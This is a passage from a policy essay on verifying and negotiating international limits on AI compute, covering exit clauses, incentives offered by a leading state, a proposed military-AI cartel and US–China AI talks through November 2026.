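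Hidden datacentres are the main weakness of such limits. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings that house only 15 per cent. Official inspectors should do better, because Epoch looked only for large sites and had no power to demand answers. But satellites may miss a datacentre that uses less than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Half a million missing H100s could fit in 50 such sites.

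The danger from a hidden site depends on how high negotiators set the limit. A hidden site with 10,000 chips adds 1 per cent to the total of a state allowed a million chips, but doubles the total of a state allowed only 10,000. For the same reason, Coe and Vaynman note, limiting a state to 100 nuclear weapons takes less inspection than limiting it to none. A high limit on AI is easier to enforce, but it also permits more dangerous work.

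Checking what declared chips are doing is harder than counting them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a state could split one large training run among several innocent-looking datacentres. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would combine continuous inspection with slower connections between chips, so that companies could run existing models but not easily train large new ones. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspectors could start visiting sites now, but visits take a lot of labour and cannot show what happens between them.

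*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence gathering need little new technology, but they depend on people being willing to talk. Security features inside chips, taps on the cables between them and sensors that measure their power use could provide stronger evidence. Engineers have not built or tested many of these technical methods, so a determined state could probably still get around them.

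Some research aims to detect violations while protecting secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a cluster of chips and the outside world, without relying on a processor that both sides would have to trust. It does not address undeclared chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that governments could try such methods on exported chips first. For example, auditors could direct a live video tour of a datacentre or check whether a buyer's stated use of its chips fits its line of business.

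Even perfect knowledge of a training run would not show whether the resulting model was dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with nuclear inspections, in which experts measured neutrons to tell apart two missiles that looked identical. They know of no comparable measurement for AI. Until there is one, they think rivals could at least exchange information about their military AI. Such an exchange requires no limits, so it would not create a dispute over either side's rank.

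Better algorithms weaken every limit on compute over time. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips today and researchers halve that number each year. After about three years and four months, 10,000 chips would be enough, and a state could do the whole run at a site that satellites may miss.

### A way out

A state that is behind is more likely to accept second place for a few years than permanently, so how a limit ends matters as much as the level at which it is set. Finke compared the arms and environmental treaties most relevant to AI and found that none defines what the parties must achieve before they can end the treaty. Most provide only a way for a dissatisfied member to withdraw.

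He judges possible exit conditions by four criteria. He gives the most weight to accuracy, meaning that a condition is met only when the dangers have been dealt with. Then, in descending order of weight, the condition should leave states enough sovereignty, everyone should be able to verify that it has been met, and it should have a good precedent.

| Exit condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
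|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so all parties must consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
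| Parties set the conditions later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Finke recommends combining a fixed term with conditions for relaxing the limit. The limit would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A state could leave earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

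He includes this right to leave mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up, and he bases the four-month figure on the fastest construction of a frontier datacentre so far. If no outsider could catch up, he would omit the right. But a follower inside the agreement may value it highly, because a state that may lawfully leave and compete again still has a chance to reverse its inferiority.

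In the earlier example, the follower had a 30 per cent chance of a prize worth 100, so racing was worth 30 and it would refuse a permanent freeze worth 20. It would accept a five-year freeze that preserved its chance of winning, which would be worth the same 30 plus perhaps 5 for five safer years. But if the leader spent those years stockpiling chips and cut the follower's chance to 10 per cent, the freeze would be worth only 15. An exit clause can therefore make inferiority feel temporary only if the follower could still compete when it left. The agreement would have to limit chip stockpiles as well as training, and let the follower keep its engineers and factories.

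The leader may object that the follower could catch up under the limit and then leave, as Japan left the naval treaties. A notice period gives some protection. If the leader was seven months ahead and the follower trained secretly for all four months of notice, the leader would still be three months ahead. Notice protects the leader less if the follower has already closed most of the gap under the limit.

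In the example of improving algorithms, a state could hide a dangerous run after less than three and a half years, well before Finke's first term ended. The parties would therefore need to review the limit more often than every five years, even if they did not reopen the right to leave each time.

### What the leader can offer

The leader can also make second place less bad for the follower, so the follower has less reason to insist on a chance of winning. In the same example, an offer worth more than 10 would persuade the follower to accept even the permanent freeze. But the leader might stop providing the benefits once the follower had fallen too far behind to object. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller writes that rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour.

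Shared benefits could include medicines, energy technology or a share of AI revenue. The leader would object that a richer rival can buy more weapons, and the follower would object to depending on the leader for support. The best answer to both objections is to share things with little military value and to transfer the means of making them, which the leader could not easily take back.

Chips are a more tempting offer. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how buyers use American chips, it could sell to countries that it now excludes. American companies would earn more, and the follower would get computing power. Washington would worry about military use, but it could stop further sales after a violation. The follower would worry that the monitoring equipment could also switch the chips off. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any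 enforcement action that uses tools with that power.

If the leader shares its models but runs them on its own computers, it can cut the follower off, as foreign users of Anthropic's models discovered in June 2026. If it hands over the weights, it cannot get them back. The two governments could instead place a copy in a third country and allow it to be shut down only if both agree. The leader would probably accept this only for models it could tolerate having stolen, so the arrangement would help the follower's economy more than its army.

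A joint project would do the most to avoid fixing one side in second place, because both states would own the most advanced AI together. Finke thinks such a project could spend more on safety than competing companies do, while the original limits would still apply to everyone else. But the leader would give up its lead, and the follower might become a junior partner that revealed its research and got little back, much as Moscow feared under the Baruch Plan. The best way to address these concerns is to start with safety research and have both states contribute at each step. Finke also warns that a successful project could become very powerful compared with any member state. And if the limit could not end until a particular country joined, that country could prolong it by staying out.

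A security guarantee would address the fear of coercion: the leader could promise not to use AI against the follower's nuclear forces or the systems that command them. The leader's generals might object to giving up a way to limit damage in a war, and the follower could not easily check whether the leader was keeping the promise. Mueller notes that a state can reassure a rival by remaining vulnerable to punishment, but only if the rival believes it could punish severely enough. A nuclear-armed follower would therefore do best to keep its arsenal and treat the promise as extra protection. A follower without nuclear weapons would need a protector it trusted.

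### The AI cartel

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that governments can limit AI itself. Writing in the same collection, published by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look alike and inspectors would have to see valuable secrets to tell them apart. Instead, they want governments to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI.

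One proposal is a cartel of leading states and companies. Members would give AI in weapons a hidden digital mark, run it on separate networks or special chips, and require it to show how it reaches decisions. They would audit one another and supply military AI only to allies that followed the same rules. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to rich markets.

These rules would not fix anyone in second place, because they cap nobody's capability. The follower could still object that the leader would write standards to suit its own products, and the best reply is to give the follower an equal say as a founding member. The leader could object that a rival might run unmarked military AI in secret, which is harder to answer. Vaynman and Volpe expect that armed forces could convert some civilian AI systems to military use within hours, so the absence of a mark would be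 weak evidence that a system is not for military use.

They also say a cartel could work only if members cannot keep a secret advantage for long, cheating brings only limited gains, and the first state to reach AGI does not gain an overwhelming power to eliminate its rivals. These conditions rule out the situation that makes governments fear permanent inferiority. A cartel might therefore help rivals manage AI in drones and missiles, but it could not reassure a state that expected its rival to reach a decisive lead.

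States outside the cartel would have more to complain about, since members would hold them to stricter rules than they follow themselves. Vaynman and Volpe compare this with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate exports of civilian nuclear technology. The group kept sensitive technology from India until 2008, when it granted India a contested exemption.

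## What the United States and China have been willing to agree

Between 2024 and 2026, the United States and China agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, to hold talks about AI, and to warn each other of AI incidents. Washington says they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of these commitments would slow either country's AI development, and the two countries have not adopted a freeze, a ceiling or a ratio. One explanation is that rivals accept only limits that don't risk changing which of them is ahead.

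### The nuclear understanding of 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at Biden's National Security Council, said the American experts in such exchanges focused on safety while the Chinese focused on export controls. He concluded that China's first priority was catching up and that it would not negotiate in good faith. McGuire was on the American side, and a Chinese official might reply that chip controls were the part of American AI policy that hurt China most.

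In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. Both gave up little by agreeing, since the United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022 and China had announced no plan to automate a launch.

Neither government defined "control". A president with four minutes to approve a computer's recommendation still formally makes the decision, but an outsider could not tell how much of it the computer had made.

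### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, about five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. On the flight home he told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". When they asked what kind, he mentioned "the guardrails that we talk about all the time", as Tech Times reports. A week later he said that Xi "acknowledges how well we're doing" and saw the contest as one between their two countries, according to *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China's Xi* (Guldogan, 2026).

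All of this comes from Trump's account of private conversations. Beijing said nothing specific about guardrails, and the two sides signed nothing on AI, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). During the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could hold AI talks with China "because we are in the lead". If that is its reason for talking, the United States is unlikely to offer anything that would end its lead.

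### Washington, September 2026

Trump ruled out limits on AI before the September summit began, writing on social media that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He also claimed that China agreed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told the newspaper that the most likely result was a hotline, and that its usefulness would depend on who staffed it.

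In separate records, the United States and China both announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The wording is almost the same in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes.

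But the American text calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says the two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's word for AI. The Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and mentions no agreement about terms. Bessent himself had called it the "U.S.-China AI Dialogue" a few days earlier. The difference in names is harmless while the two sides only talk, but it could matter a great deal in a binding agreement. A government could claim that a rule on "super intelligence" covered only systems far better than humans, and therefore no system that yet existed.

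In Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's Commerce Ministry places the dialogue under the two countries' trade talks, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, and says they have already held a first session. This puts AI safety before senior officials who can make decisions. But disputes over tariffs and chips could also disrupt the dialogue, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

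Both records include the incident channel, but neither describes how it would work. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to qualify or what each side would report. A useful rule would have to establish, for example, whether Washington should tell Beijing about an event like July's attack on Hugging Face. By mid-November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

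### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent set out his hopes for the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier suggested discussing AI agents that nobody can control, and cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports.

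Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced new limits on Chinese access to chips. In the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The account does not mention chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

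The next day Bessent announced something more specific on American television. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in three ways:

- Humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

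These are quite different rules. If a commander orders an attack and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets, the attack would break the first rule and might break the second, but the commander's order would satisfy the third.

Only the American side has described this agreement. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement from the talks mentions it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Xi's general call for human control is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it.

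In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected "globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" AI, but also said "we have to be careful". On 20 November he said that the United States and China could set up joint safeguards, and at the same press conference repeated his line that "whoever wins SI wins", as reported in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

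These statements are consistent if Trump objects to global rules and to anything that would slow American companies, but not to safeguards agreed with China alone. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in the same article, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage.

### Which items would change the ranking?

The table sorts the main items by what they would do to the two countries' relative position if both complied.

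| Item | Position of the two governments | What outsiders could check | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Both record it | Almost nothing | None |
| AI dialogue | Both record it, under different names | Whether sessions take place | None |
| Incident channel | Both record it | Whether it has staff and written rules | Slight, since an alert can reveal a capability |
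| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expects it | Any methods they publish | Slight gain for the side that knows less |
| Humans in military decisions | Only Washington reports it | Very little | None if loose, possibly large if strict |
| Slower AI development | Trump refuses, and Beijing rejects Amodei's version | Large datacentres, but not everything done in them | None if both slow equally, large under a common ceiling |
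| Looser American chip controls | Beijing wants them, Trump keeps the main limits | Licences and sales | Gain for China |
| Global rules for AI | Xi favours a leading UN role, Trump refuses | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules |

The agreed items fit the hypothesis well, and Bessent defended the military agreement on the same grounds, saying it had "nothing to do with competition". That may be true only while the agreement stays vague. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an enemy does. A strict rule requiring officers to review each decision would slow both sides, and the side that relied more on speed would lose more.

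Nuclear diplomacy in Shenzhen followed a similar pattern. Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. That principle did not affect their countries' relative strength. But the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in its report on the declaration, called three-way negotiations neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two.

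The refused items fit the hypothesis less well. American chip controls restrict only one side, so Trump refused a concession when he kept them, which does not show that he would refuse a limit on both countries' compute. Neither government has publicly proposed such a limit, so the talks have not tested that part of the hypothesis.

Both governments oppose slowing AI development. A limit that lowers one country's rank must raise the other's, so a government that cared only about rank should welcome any limit that favoured it. Fear of losing rank could still explain their opposition if each expected to gain from an unrestricted race, or if each thought the other would cheat. But Trump dismisses the danger and Beijing is confident in regulation, and either view would be enough to make a slowdown seem pointless, whatever its effect on rank.

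The hypothesis can also become too easy to defend. An equal slowdown would preserve the gap if both sides obeyed, so on a simple reading, rejecting one counts against the hypothesis. A defender could reply that cheating might change the ranking, but governments can cheat on almost any agreement, so this reply could excuse any refusal. A fair test would classify each proposal before the governments responded to it.

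### Are the talks only at an early stage?

Everything the two governments have agreed to is also easy to carry out. A hotline costs almost nothing, and neither the dialogue nor the statements on human control require inspections. The governments may have started with the easiest items, in which case limits on compute and the pace of development could come later.

Cold War history gives this explanation some support. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline and banned most nuclear tests in 1963, but did not limit their missiles until 1972. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, their AI dialogue was only two months old, although officials from the two countries had first discussed AI in Geneva two and a half years before the meeting. The change of American president in between may explain part of the slow progress, but it cannot explain why the incident channel still had no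 published rules.

A third possibility is that Beijing values the talks mainly for their effect on the wider relationship. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), thinks Xi aimed "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero likewise says China needs to stop a spiral of new export controls. A government with this aim would readily agree to more meetings but care little about the results.

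Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the summits should be judged by whether they lead to working arrangements. For the incident channel, that would mean named staff, a written definition of a serious incident and regular drills. Putting these in place would be good evidence that the governments are not stalling. It would not show whether agreement has been limited because they worry about their ranking or because the talks are at an early stage. In either case, we would expect them to finish an easy project that doesn't change their relative positions.

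A serious negotiation over something that affects which country is ahead in AI, such as a shared limit on the compute used in one training run, would be more informative. If the two governments have not reached that subject only because the talks are new, they would probably do so once the channel has worked for a while. If they accept only measures that leave their relative positions unchanged, they would probably keep adding safeguards, perhaps including expensive ones such as jointly inspected tests of whether AI models can help with biological weapons, but still avoid limits on compute.

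Suppose someone thinks the two explanations are equally likely. She puts the chance of a negotiation over compute within two years at 40 per cent if the talks are at an early stage, and at 5 per cent if ranking decides. A negotiation would make the early-stage explanation eight times as likely as the other. Two years without one would raise the probability of the ranking explanation only from 50 to about 61 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the silence about compute so far is only weak evidence for the ranking explanation.

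Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariff cuts and the trade truce still unsettled. A joint text on military AI there would show that both governments accepted Bessent's account. It would show more about their intentions if it also defined which decisions need a human, since a precise rule could constrain one side more than the other.
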